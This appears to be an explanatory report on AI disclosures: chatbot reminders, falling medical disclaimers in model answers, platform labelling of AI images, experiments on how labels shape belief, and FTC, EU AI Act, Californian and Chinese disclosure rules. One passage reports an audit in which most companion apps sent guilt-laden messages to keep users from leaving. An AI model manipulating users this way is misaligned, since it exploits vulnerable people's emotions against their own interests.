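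Supporters of reminders could reply that people who know they are talking to a chatbot may not keep it in mind during an emotional conversation. The objection also concerns people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, so it is weaker for a young child who may be unsure what it is. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves accept that reminders may be useful in some situations, and they want research on when to send them. A reminder during a conversation about homework is probably less risky than one sent while someone is describing their loneliness.

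The basic banner in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, "This chatbot is AI, not human," offers limited evidence for either side. It did not change how understood or cared for people felt, so it neither weakened a bond nor visibly worsened the experience. But participants had just met the chatbot, and the experiment did not measure distress. It was also far too small to detect a rare crisis. If a reminder seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a group of about 650 people would most likely include no such case.

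A useful trial would randomly assign people who already use companion chatbots to receive regular reminders, reminders timed to avoid emotional moments, or none, and would need to follow their attachment, loneliness and distress for months. It could also compare reminders with changes to the chatbot's behaviour, because making users feel guilty for leaving conflicts with reminding them that the chatbot is software. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six companion apps used manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt, when users tried to say goodbye.

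### The decline of medical disclaimers

While lawmakers have been adding reminders to companion chatbots, AI models have largely stopped adding disclaimers to medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and early 2025, three times each. They counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or that its answer could not replace professional advice.

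| Year of the models' release | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it may not represent the industry at that time. But the rate also fell across OpenAI's own models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5.

Even the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, added a disclaimer to only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer could be dangerous, compared with 80.7% of its answers about mental health.

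The evidence on medical images is less clear. The researchers also asked models to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and reported that disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second number doesn't match their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. A simple average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%, which is still a decline but a much smaller one.

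Models that read the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers, which might suggest that developers dropped them as performance improved. O'Donnell reports in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* that Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people interact with AI, thinks removing disclaimers may be a way to win trust and increase use. Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause because the companies do not publish how they design these safety features.

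The researchers collected the models' answers through developer APIs, so the figures don't cover notices in the surrounding interface, such as the line under ChatGPT's text box. The count also left out suggestions to consult a doctor, because these don't state the model's own limits, so the decline doesn't show that models recommend doctors less often. Such a suggestion may be more useful to a patient than a disclaimer. Most people can't check a mammogram reading the way Vicente and Matute's participants could check a tissue image, but they can ask a doctor to. The study also didn't test whether patients who saw the old disclaimers behaved more safely.

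## Experiments on labels for AI-generated content

Users can't notice an indicator that is missing, such as a disclaimer for patients that a model has stopped adding or an AI label that a platform never applied. Platforms label more AI content than they did in 2025 but still miss a lot of it. When a label does appear, people tend to believe the post a little less. They also seem to use the label to judge whether the post is true, although it only describes how someone made the picture or text.

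### How much AI content carries a label

Platforms find AI content mainly through signals that AI tools leave in the file, such as a tag in its metadata or an invisible watermark. In autumn 2025, Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, tested this system by uploading 516 posts with AI images and videos to five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

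Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram had improved by March 2026. Many of the remaining failures arose because companies record AI origin in different ways. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Meta's tool writes a plain tag into the file, while OpenAI's and Google's tools attach a signed record under a standard called C2PA. LinkedIn read the signed record but not the plain tag, and Instagram seemed to do the reverse.

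In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a similar test for *Drowning in AI Slop*. They used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, then uploaded them to four platforms.

| Share of test uploads labelled | March 2026 (Indicator) | September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
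| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| X | – | 7 of 17 (41%) |

The two tests used different tools, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Instagram's improvement is probably real, though, because in September it labelled all five uploads made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the only companies whose tools were in the March test. The four platforms together labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). Excluding the two of the 17 files that carried no machine-readable signal raises the rate only to 65%, so the platforms missed many signals that were present.

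These were easy cases, because the files came straight from the AI tool. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, they found that the platforms had stripped out most of the signals. If someone downloads a labelled video and posts it elsewhere, the next platform may therefore have little to detect.

Labels were rarer on deepfakes, where they mattered most. The researchers examined 400 posts found by searching for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and judged 43 to be deepfakes, meaning realistic fabricated or altered scenes that a viewer could take for real. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had an AI label from the platform. Because the sample was so small, the true rate for similar posts could plausibly be between about 20% and 47%. The researchers also counted only clear cases, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

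In the researchers' wider collection of 10,722 posts, 40% of the labels on Instagram and 18% of those on YouTube appeared only in the post's description, but none on TikTok or X did. Meta publishes a count of label "views", but its *Labeling AI Content* explains that a view means the label was rendered, so the count doesn't show how many people noticed it.

Platforms are trying different ways to get more AI-generated content labelled. Since May 2026, YouTube has added a label itself when its systems detect significant realistic AI use that the creator hasn't disclosed, TechRound reports. The label does not reduce a video's recommendations or stop it from earning money, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026). Instagram, which is owned by Meta, will stop recommending creators who break its new labelling rule, according to Hutchinson's *Instagram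 expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (2026). Its previous rule for creators covered video and audio but not images. Both companies let creators challenge mistakes, since wider detection will catch some human-made work.

### Labels about origin and labels about harm

A label can describe how an image was made, or it can warn that the image may mislead. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had called misleading. Most posts had a small banner below the image, and its wording varied.

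In the first experiment, a banner stating that AI had generated the content lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. That would put the average person who saw the banner at about the 44th percentile of those who saw no label. A banner describing the content as altered, manipulated or fabricated lowered belief by 0.27, and one headed "False", which mentioned independent fact-checkers, lowered it by 0.23. In the second experiment, a banner that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34.

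The labels affected sharing differently from belief. The banner that mentioned only AI had no clear effect on people's stated willingness to share the post in either experiment, while the three other labels in the first experiment all reduced it. People can't have forgotten the banner when asked about sharing, because that question came straight after the post. The researchers asked about belief only after an unrelated task. Some people may share a picture because it is funny or striking, whether or not they believe it.

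However, the experiments don't show that the AI label leaves sharing unchanged. The two estimates average to a drop of about 0.06, with a plausible range from a drop of 0.14 to a rise of 0.02. Sharing may therefore have fallen as much as belief did in the first experiment. Participants also only stated their intentions about a single post, and they may act differently in a feed.

Wittenberg and colleagues conclude that origin labels suit a platform that only wants to inform viewers, and that warnings about harm suit one that wants to limit misinformation. A platform can apply an origin label automatically when it finds a signal in the file. Warnings are harder to apply because no such signal shows whether a caption is misleading. Someone has to check the claim, which takes time and can lead to disputes.

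Some respondents said they missed the banner at first glance, so the effect on people who read it was probably larger than these averages. In a real feed the average effect would be smaller, partly because most deepfakes may have no label. If only a third have one, labels that lower belief by 0.14 would lower average belief across all deepfakes by about 0.05.

Every post in these experiments was misleading, so anyone who became more doubtful moved in the right direction. The results therefore can't show whether the labels helped people think about the claim or just made them distrust anything with a label. Respondents said that even the banner about AI helped them at least somewhat to tell whether the content was true, which suggests that many drew conclusions beyond its wording.

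### Using origin as a guide to truth

An experiment needs both true and false claims, and both human-made and generated images, to distinguish better judgement from general distrust. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, used all four combinations. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union, who decided whether each post's claim was true. One group saw no labels. In a second group, every generated image was labelled "AI-Generated" in its top right corner. In a third group, one in three images was mislabelled, so some generated images had no label and some human-made ones had one.

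The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that did not. The changes in the odds of believing a claim are approximate because they were calculated from the rounded coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

| Image | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-generated** | *Example: Lady Gaga will appear in a television series.* Odds of belief about a fifth lower, a change for the worse | *Example: migrants stormed a hospital in Birmingham.* Odds of belief about a fifth lower, a change for the better |
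| **Human-made** | *Example: people tried to save ballots from a fire.* No clear change | *Example: an unknown species appeared in Chernobyl.* Odds of belief about a sixth higher, a change for the worse |

Labels lowered belief in claims with generated images by about the same amount whether the claims were true or false. People seem to have taken a label as a sign that a claim was false and the absence of one as a sign that it was true. The changes were small in absolute terms. For example, people correctly rejected false claims with generated images 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% when it was not.

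Overall, the labels did not help people tell true claims from false ones. On a standard measure of that ability, the groups with labels scored 0.41 and the group without them scored 0.47. The difference was barely statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that labels made judgement worse.

The design left little room for improvement. Half of the claims with generated images were false, and so were half of those with human-made images, so a person who knew an image's origin knew nothing more about the claim. Falsehoods may be more common among AI images in a real feed, and the label would then be a useful clue. Here is an invented feed of 100 posts in which that is the case and every label is correct:

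| Invented figures | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated image, labelled | 20 | 10 |
| Human-made image, no label | 55 | 15 |

Suppose that 30 of 100 posts have AI images and carry a label, and the other 70 use real photographs. Ten of the labelled posts are false (a third), compared with 15 of the others (about a fifth). Someone who rejects every labelled post and believes the rest will be right about only 65 posts, while someone who believes everything will be right about 75, because rejecting the labelled posts avoids ten false claims but also rejects 20 true ones. Rejecting labelled posts produces more correct judgements only if more than half of them are false, and it doesn't help people spot the 15 false claims that use real photographs.

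The experiment probably encouraged people to rely on labels. The researchers told participants to look for false claims and explained the labels in advance, so the labels may have looked like hints. They also couldn't find enough real posts that used a generated image to illustrate a true claim, so they made some by rewriting the captions of false posts. Some of those posts may have seemed odd regardless of the label.

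People were poor at noticing missing labels. In the group that saw a label on every generated image, 67% said afterwards that they had noticed generated images without one. In the group where four of the 12 generated images lacked a label, 72% said so. If people in the second group who didn't notice the missing labels were as likely to say they had as people in the first group, only about 14% noticed them. Still, 76% of those who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms.

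### The implied truth effect

Increased belief in unlabelled posts has a precedent in fact-checking research, where Pennycook and colleagues found that people trust stories without a warning more when other stories carry a warning that they are false. Höltervennhoff and colleagues explain this implied truth effect as an assumption that the unmarked stories have passed a check, though nobody may have looked at them yet. Mitrevska and colleagues report that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

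A missing AI label can mislead a viewer in two steps. The viewer concludes that the picture is a real photograph, and then that the claim it accompanies is true. The second step would be unsafe even with perfect labelling, because people often mislead others with real photographs from a different place or time. This reasoning may be why participants became more likely to believe false claims with human-made images.

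When platforms label only some deepfakes, a missing label is an unreliable sign that a post is not one. About 11% of the 400 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined were deepfakes. Setting aside the labelled posts would have left 29 deepfakes, or about 8% of the remaining posts, so the absence of a label should have reassured a viewer only slightly. Someone who assumed that the platforms had labelled every deepfake would have put the risk at zero.

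Unlabelled deepfakes may also be more dangerous than labelled ones, because people who want to deceive can remove the signals from a file, while those who openly share AI art have little reason to. In the same study, AI content was labelled much more often when researchers found it through words such as "madewithai", which suggests that labels are most common where creators are already open about using AI.

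Better coverage would not fully solve the problem. As platforms label more AI content, viewers have better reason to trust an unlabelled post, so each unlabelled fake may become more convincing. If coverage of deepfakes rose from one-third to two-thirds, the number without a label would halve. Those posts would deceive fewer people in total unless each one fooled at least twice as many as before, which seems unlikely given the small effects in the experiment.

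Researchers disagree about how far the implied truth effect applies to AI labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi tested AI labels on news headlines and found no increase in trust in the unlabelled ones. People may react differently to pictures, or the effect may be too small for some experiments to detect. Wittenberg and colleagues, who call the possible effect "implied authenticity", could not test it because each of their participants saw only one post.

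### Labels on articles

Labels can also make people doubt accurate text. In the British experiment by Wang and colleagues, a label slightly lowered the perceived accuracy of an article about universal basic income, a policy of regular payments to everyone. The page looked like BBC News, and the label was a sentence attributing the article to ChatGPT, with a round "AI" icon.

The label had little other effect. Interest in learning about the policy fell by 0.096 points on a four-point scale, but support for the policy and general concern about online misinformation did not measurably change. A label can therefore make an article seem less accurate without changing readers' views on its subject. People often hold political opinions for reasons that one article won't change, so an experiment on an unfamiliar topic might find a larger effect.

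The researchers had first given half of the participants a short explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism, expecting it to strengthen the label's effect, but the explanation weakened it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation, and by only about 0.08 among those who had. Surprise may therefore account for part of the label's effect. The experiment took place in mid-2024, when many people in Britain had heard little about generative AI, so the same label might matter less today. However, the comparison between these two groups was one of many in the study and needs repeating.

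### Position, size and wording

People prefer more detailed labels, but the added detail may not change what they think of the content. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 105 people, nearly all undergraduates, six AI images with labels of varying detail. The shortest label stated only that the image was AI-generated. A longer one described the image and named the AI model, and the longest added that the image might not show real events.

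Students rated the longest label about 0.7 points clearer and 1.1 points more informative than the shortest on a five-point scale, and they trusted it more. But the level of detail didn't significantly affect how believable they found the images or how likely they were to share them. The subject of the image mattered more, as students found pictures of scenery, animals and people more believable than pictures of protests and police. Every AI image had a label, so the study can't show whether any label was better than none. The researchers also put the labels directly in front of the students, who might have scrolled past the longest one at home.

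| Experiment | Label | Position | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Statement that AI generated the content | Small banner below the image | 0.14 standard deviations lower for misleading claims |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | "AI-Generated" | Top right corner of the image | Slightly lower for true and false claims alike |
| Wang and colleagues | Sentence naming ChatGPT, with an icon | End of the article | 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale |
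| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Three levels of detail | Shown with each image | No clear difference between levels |

More prominent labels did not always have larger effects. A sentence at the end of an article lowered perceived accuracy, while Gallegos and colleagues found no clear effect from a statement that nearly everyone registered. The kind of content may explain some of this. A photograph is evidence that something happened, so learning that AI generated it removes a reason to believe the claim. Learning that AI wrote an argument for paying college athletes doesn't change how good the argument is. But the experiments also measured belief in different ways, and none of the four in the table tested the same label in different positions, so they can't isolate the effect of placement.

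The evidence on wording is firmer, because Wittenberg and colleagues changed the text while keeping the banner's design and position the same. In earlier research described by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people correctly associated "AI Generated" with AI content, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. Labeling a harmless edited photograph "Manipulated" would therefore imply that its creator meant to mislead people. Meta changed even the milder "Made with AI" to "AI info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their pictures.

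The new wording is less accusatory but also less informative, since it doesn't show whether AI made the whole picture or only removed a stray object. One magazine creator interviewed by LeeYouk did not disclose small AI edits, partly for fear that viewers would assume AI had made the entire post and scroll past. A label that showed how much AI had done could reduce that fear. About a quarter of the students in the study of label detail wanted to know whether an image was fully or partly AI-made. The label would have to be short, because someone scrolling may look at the whole post for only a few seconds.

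## What the law counts as an adequate disclosure

An AI label might be visible only after people expand a post's description. Whether that satisfies the law depends on which of three tests a rule applies. An existence test requires only that the disclosure be available somewhere, even on a page that nobody opens. A reasonable-notice test requires the company to place and word the disclosure so that a reasonable person would notice and understand it. An uptake test requires that people actually understood it.

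A regulator can check whether a disclosure exists by searching the product, and can usually judge from a screenshot whether it gives reasonable notice. Determining whether users took it in requires evidence from users, such as answers to recall questions. Most of the American, European and Chinese rules on transparency indicators apply some version of the reasonable-notice test.

### Fine print and the overall impression

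In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Misleading a significant minority of them is enough. A company therefore needs a disclosure when its product or advertising would otherwise give a false impression, and the disclosure must be "clear and conspicuous".

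The FTC's 2023 guides on endorsements define that phrase as difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand, and add that an online disclosure should be unavoidable. Under the more detailed *.com Disclosures*, the agency's 2013 guide to digital advertising, advertisers should put a disclosure close to the claim it qualifies, make it stand out in size and colour, keep other elements from distracting from it, and use plain words. If they put details behind a link, they should monitor how many people click it and change the link if few do. They should also improve a disclosure if a significant share of reasonable consumers do not notice or understand it. Neither guide is binding law, but both show how the agency interprets the ban.

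An accurate disclosure can still be legally inadequate. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a federal appeals court considered a mailing that contained a cheque, usually for $3.50, attached to a form that looked like an invoice. Under the small print on the back, anyone who cashed the cheque agreed to pay a monthly fee for internet access. About 225,000 people and small businesses cashed one, and the charges then appeared on their phone bills. The court held that the mailing was deceptive because its overall impression was likely to mislead people, even though the small print was true.

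The court gave weight to evidence that people had been deceived, though the FTC did not have to prove that anyone had. Fewer than 1% of those billed ever logged on to the service, which suggests that most didn't know they had bought it. Usage records can therefore help show that a notice failed.

The same reasoning limits what an AI disclaimer can do. A line warning of mistakes reasonably qualifies an ad that calls a chatbot a helpful first step in preparing a tax return. But it contradicts an ad that says the chatbot never gets a tax return wrong, and readers who remember only the headline will still be misled.

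### Two web pages with easily missed terms

American judges have examined small online notices most closely in contract disputes. A company that wants to hold a customer to its terms of use must show that the customer knew about them or that the page gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them.

In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a customer ordered two discounted tablets from the bookseller's website, and the company cancelled the order. He sued, and the company argued that its terms of use required private arbitration. A green, underlined "Terms of Use" link appeared at the bottom left of every page, and during checkout it was close to the button for continuing. But nothing on the page told customers that buying meant accepting the terms, and the customer had never read them. The appeals court ruled that he was not bound, because a visible link near a button was not enough without some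 prompt to read the terms or agree to them.

*Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022) involved websites that offered rewards such as gift cards in return for personal details. Visitors pressed a large green button to continue. Above it, a sentence beginning "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions" appeared in what the court called "tiny gray font", much smaller than the text around it. Its links were underlined but the same grey. The court found the notice too inconspicuous, and also objected that the websites did not tell visitors that pressing the button meant agreeing.

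Both courts applied the reasonable-notice test. They judged from the screens what a sensible visitor would have noticed, without asking for an experiment. Proof that a customer had read the terms would have helped the companies, but they did not need it if the page was clear enough.

These rulings decide only whether a contract binds a customer, and they don't require a chatbot to carry a disclaimer. They matter more directly when a company relies on its terms of use to warn people that answers may be wrong, and they are a good guide to how an American judge might view small grey text elsewhere.

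### Article 50 of the AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the organisations that develop AI systems, to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with AI. Providers must also put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. People must receive this information "in a clear and distinguishable manner" by their first interaction or exposure, according to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page.

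The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what "clear" and "distinguishable" mean. "Clear" information is noticeable, easy to understand and accessible to people with disabilities. "Distinguishable" information is easy to tell apart from whatever surrounds it. A notice fails if people can easily overlook it under normal conditions, for example because it is in a manual, a hidden menu or the terms of use. Evidence that volunteers spotted a label after researchers told them to read it therefore doesn't show that the label meets this standard. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

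For chatbots, the European Commission recommends a prominent banner or an opening message, with a constant label where the risk justifies it. It suggests placing notices near the text input box. A vague word such as "assistant" is not enough by itself, nor is a general statement that a website uses AI. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, including health and financial advice, companion chatbots and services used by children. It also advises companies to keep notices proportionate so that users don't develop "banner blindness", its term for habituation. These two recommendations are in tension, and the guidelines set no interval for reminders.

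A chatbot needs no notice if its artificial nature is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The European Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases with almost no doubt. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies. A chatbot open to the general public doesn't qualify if its users include people, such as children, for whom its nature is less obvious.

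Article 50 covers only some of the indicators that users see. It requires a chatbot to identify itself as AI, but not to warn that its answers may be wrong, cite its sources or show its uncertainty. EU consumer law separately forbids misleading people about a product's main characteristics, so a company could break the law by exaggerating a chatbot's accuracy even if it complied with Article 50.

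A missing label on social media does not always breach Article 50 either. Most of the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined had no platform label, even though the duty to disclose had already begun. That duty falls on whoever used the AI system, not on a platform that hosts the result. It does not cover people acting in a purely personal capacity or deepfakes made before August. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the steps that very large platforms may take to reduce risks.

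### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act's transparency rules already apply, although the EU has postponed other parts of the Act. Article 50, which contains these rules, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page updated in November. The EU's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

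| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Label deepfakes and certain public-interest text | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks in the output of new systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Put the same marks in the output of systems already on the market before August | 2 December 2026 |
| Meet the rules for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |

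The only Article 50 requirement to be delayed was machine-readable marking for older systems, and that grace period ended on 2 December. The guidelines limit it to these marks, although one of the Commission's question-and-answer pages describes it as covering visible labels too. Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

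### The code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the rules on marks and labels. One section covers machine-readable marks, and another covers visible labels for deepfakes and text. The code does not cover the notice that tells people they are talking to a chatbot, so companies have to rely on the law and the guidelines to work out what that notice requires.

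The section on visible labels sets design rules for what counts as "clear and distinguishable". The label's main element must be the letters "AI". People must be able to recognise it immediately, without clicking and without "sustained attention", and it must stay visible long enough to be noticed in normal viewing. It should sit on the content, clear of other overlays, for example in the top right corner of a picture. On a video, it must appear at the start, after interruptions such as advertisements and, where possible, at regular intervals. A label that appears only in an expandable description would fail these rules. The code is more lenient about art and satire.

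The European Commission also offers free icons, which researchers tested with users in several EU countries. All the designs scored well for noticeability, but those with an added word such as "modified" did significantly better. That fits the experiment on video advertisements in which text raised awareness of AI more than an icon did. The code gives no percentages, and the Commission had not yet published the study's promised findings and methods when it released the code. Icons that do well in a survey may also go unnoticed in a feed.

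Under the code, the label indicates where content came from, not whether it is trustworthy. In the experiments on AI images, however, many viewers used labels to judge trustworthiness. A label can therefore meet every design rule while people still misunderstand what it means.

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one section, according to a list from the European Commission (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft signed the section on machine-readable marks but not the one on visible labels. The visible-label section is for organisations that publish deepfakes or AI-written text, which makes these companies' absence from it less concerning. However, their signatures on the other section are not evidence that users will see any disclosure.

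### California's two laws

California has separate laws for companion chatbots and for generated media. The companion law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not ordinary customer-service bots. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the companion was human, its operator must give a "clear and conspicuous" notice that it is not human. The law does not set how often operators must show adults this notice.

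The rules are stricter for users whom the operator knows to be minors. The operator must tell them that they are dealing with AI. During a continuing conversation, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. A teenager who chats for two hours every evening might therefore never see a reminder, depending on how the operator counts a continuing conversation. Whether such reminders help is disputed. The law also lets people harmed by a violation sue for damages.

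The California AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from January to 2 August 2026. These companies must embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems produce, and provide a free tool for detecting it. They must also let users add a visible label that is clear, conspicuous and understandable to a reasonable person. Because this label is optional, someone making a fake video to deceive others can decline it, and viewers will then depend on a platform or a detection tool to find the hidden disclosure. The act does not cover text, which excludes most chatbot answers.

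### China's labelling measures

China requires visible labels more widely. Four government agencies issued labelling measures that took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard. The measures distinguish explicit labels, which users can clearly perceive, from implicit ones in a file's metadata.

| Content | Where the explicit label goes |
|---|---|
| Text | At the start, end or a suitable point in the middle, or prominently in the chat interface or around the text |
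| Audio | A spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm at the start, end or middle, or a prominent notice in the interface |
| Image | A prominent notice in a suitable place |
| Video | A prominent notice on the opening frame and around the player, with optional repeats in the middle or at the end |

The technical standard also requires lettering on an image to be at least 5% as tall as the image's shortest side, or 54 pixels if that side is 1,080 pixels. A label at the start of a video must last at least two seconds. Inspectors can easily check these measurements, but two seconds is short for someone still deciding whether to watch, and a viewer who joins the clip halfway through will miss the label.

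Platforms also have duties. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform must add a prominent notice. If the metadata is missing but the uploader declares the content AI-generated, the notice says that it may be. If the platform only detects signs of AI, the notice describes the content as suspected of being AI-generated. These three notices are more informative than a single label, but only if viewers understand the difference between "may be" and "suspected".

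The measures leave one gap that resembles California's. A user can ask an AI service for a file without an explicit label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record of the request for at least six months. Anyone who then posts the file has to declare that AI made it.

### A small grey line under a chat box

Suppose an online shop has a help chatbot called Mia, with a photograph of a smiling woman. Below the box where customers type, small, pale grey text reads "Mia is an AI and can make mistakes." Nothing else on the page mentions AI.

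The line passes the existence test, because it is on the screen in plain words. It probably fails the reasonable-notice test. Its position is good, since it is close to where people type, but its size and colour are much like those of the sentence in *Berman*. The name and photograph make matters worse by suggesting a person. The result varies somewhat between the rules:

| Rule | Likely result for the grey line |
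|---|---|
| FTC standard | Fails if the page would otherwise lead customers to think Mia is human and that matters to them, since the line is easy to miss |
| EU Article 50 | Probably fails, because customers could easily overlook it in normal use |
| California's SB 243 | Does not apply to a shop's help chatbot; on a companion app, the line would probably not be conspicuous enough |
| China's measures | A notice in the chat interface is allowed, but this one is probably not prominent enough |

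The shop could easily fix most of this by having the chatbot open each conversation with "I'm Mia, an AI assistant" in normal-sized text. Removing the photograph would also help.

A screenshot cannot show whether Mia's line passes the uptake test. If the line did no better than the note below the German nutrition texts, more than six in ten customers would miss it. Most of them might still recognise a chatbot, as participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment did even without a label. The line could therefore fail as a notice even though nearly everyone knew what it was meant to tell them. Customers could also read the line and still misunderstand it, if they took "can make mistakes" to cover only trivial slips.

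ChatGPT's disclaimer warns about errors but doesn't mention AI, so it relies on people knowing what ChatGPT is. Copying that wording alone would be a weak way to comply with Article 50, which concerns whether users know they are talking to an AI rather than whether its answers are accurate.

### Whether companies must show that users noticed

None of these rules requires a company to produce evidence that its users noticed a disclosure. Signatories to the EU code who regularly publish deepfakes must check that their labels follow the design rules and review credible reports of missing or incorrect labels, but they do not have to ask viewers what they saw. From July 2027, companion chatbot operators in California must report each year on how often they refer users to crisis services, but not on whether anyone noticed the reminders.

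The FTC's advertising guide comes closest, advising companies to monitor clicks and improve disclosures that people miss. But this advice has more force once a company has signs of a problem than before it has looked for any.

Evidence about whether users notice a disclosure can still matter in a dispute. The FTC could use a survey or a company's own logs to show that people were misled, as login records helped to show in *Cyberspace.com*. In the EU, anyone affected can complain to the authorities, and a well-designed recall study would strongly support a claim that people easily overlook a notice. If a company's own tests show that users miss its disclaimer, the results may be used against it, which gives it a reason not to test.

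Lawmakers have practical reasons to regulate how a disclosure is designed instead of whether users notice it. A company can control the size of a label but not whether a customer reads it, and a small shop can't afford an eye-tracking study. Those reasons are weaker for a company with hundreds of millions of users, which could cheaply show a random sample of them a one-question survey. The EU has already paid for user tests of its own icons. It could ask the largest providers to pay for tests of the notices they design, and to run those tests during ordinary use.

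## Whether an ignored disclosure satisfies a duty of honesty

A company can comply with every disclosure rule and still leave its users believing something false, so legal compliance doesn't settle whether the company has been honest with them. People tend to take one of three positions on the moral question, which resemble the three legal tests. The least strict is that honesty requires only that true information be available. A stricter position is that users must reasonably be able to notice the information. The strictest is that users must take it in, or at least that the company must design its disclosure for that purpose and test whether it works.

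Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how long a landlord has to return a deposit. The chatbot answers "60 days" without hedging and cites a court ruling that doesn't exist. The real limit is 30 days. The interface displays "This assistant can make mistakes. Check important information." below the text box. The tenant waits 60 days and misses the deadline for making a claim.

### Making the truth available

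On the first position, the company did its duty to the tenant because the line was true, plainly worded and shown on the screen. A speaker can't make anyone listen, and adults are entitled to ignore advice. Information that most people ignore can also protect them if a few careful customers or journalists read it and put pressure on the company.

That last argument depends on somebody reading the disclosure. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen examined browsing records from the websites of 90 software sellers. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement. That is probably too few for ordinary customers to influence a seller, although a single journalist who reads it can still reach a large audience.

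The first position also draws on an old distinction between lying and misleading. Lying is usually defined as stating something you believe to be false, so a person can mislead someone without lying by making a true statement that leads to a false conclusion. In a story philosophers often use, men hunting Saint Athanasius met him on a river, didn't recognise him, and asked where Athanasius was. "Not far away," he answered, and they hurried on. Many people think this was better than a lie, because the pursuers drew the false conclusion themselves. The company could likewise point out that its line was true and that the tenant chose to rely on the answer.

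Jennifer Saul, a philosopher of language, argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading someone is generally no better than lying to them. In one of her examples, a dying woman asks whether her son is well. The person she asks saw him well the day before but knows he has since been killed. Answering "I saw him yesterday and he was happy and healthy" would be true, but hardly more honourable than lying by saying "He's fine." The woman would draw the false conclusion herself, but that doesn't excuse the speaker, just as a victim's leaving a bag open doesn't excuse a pickpocket.

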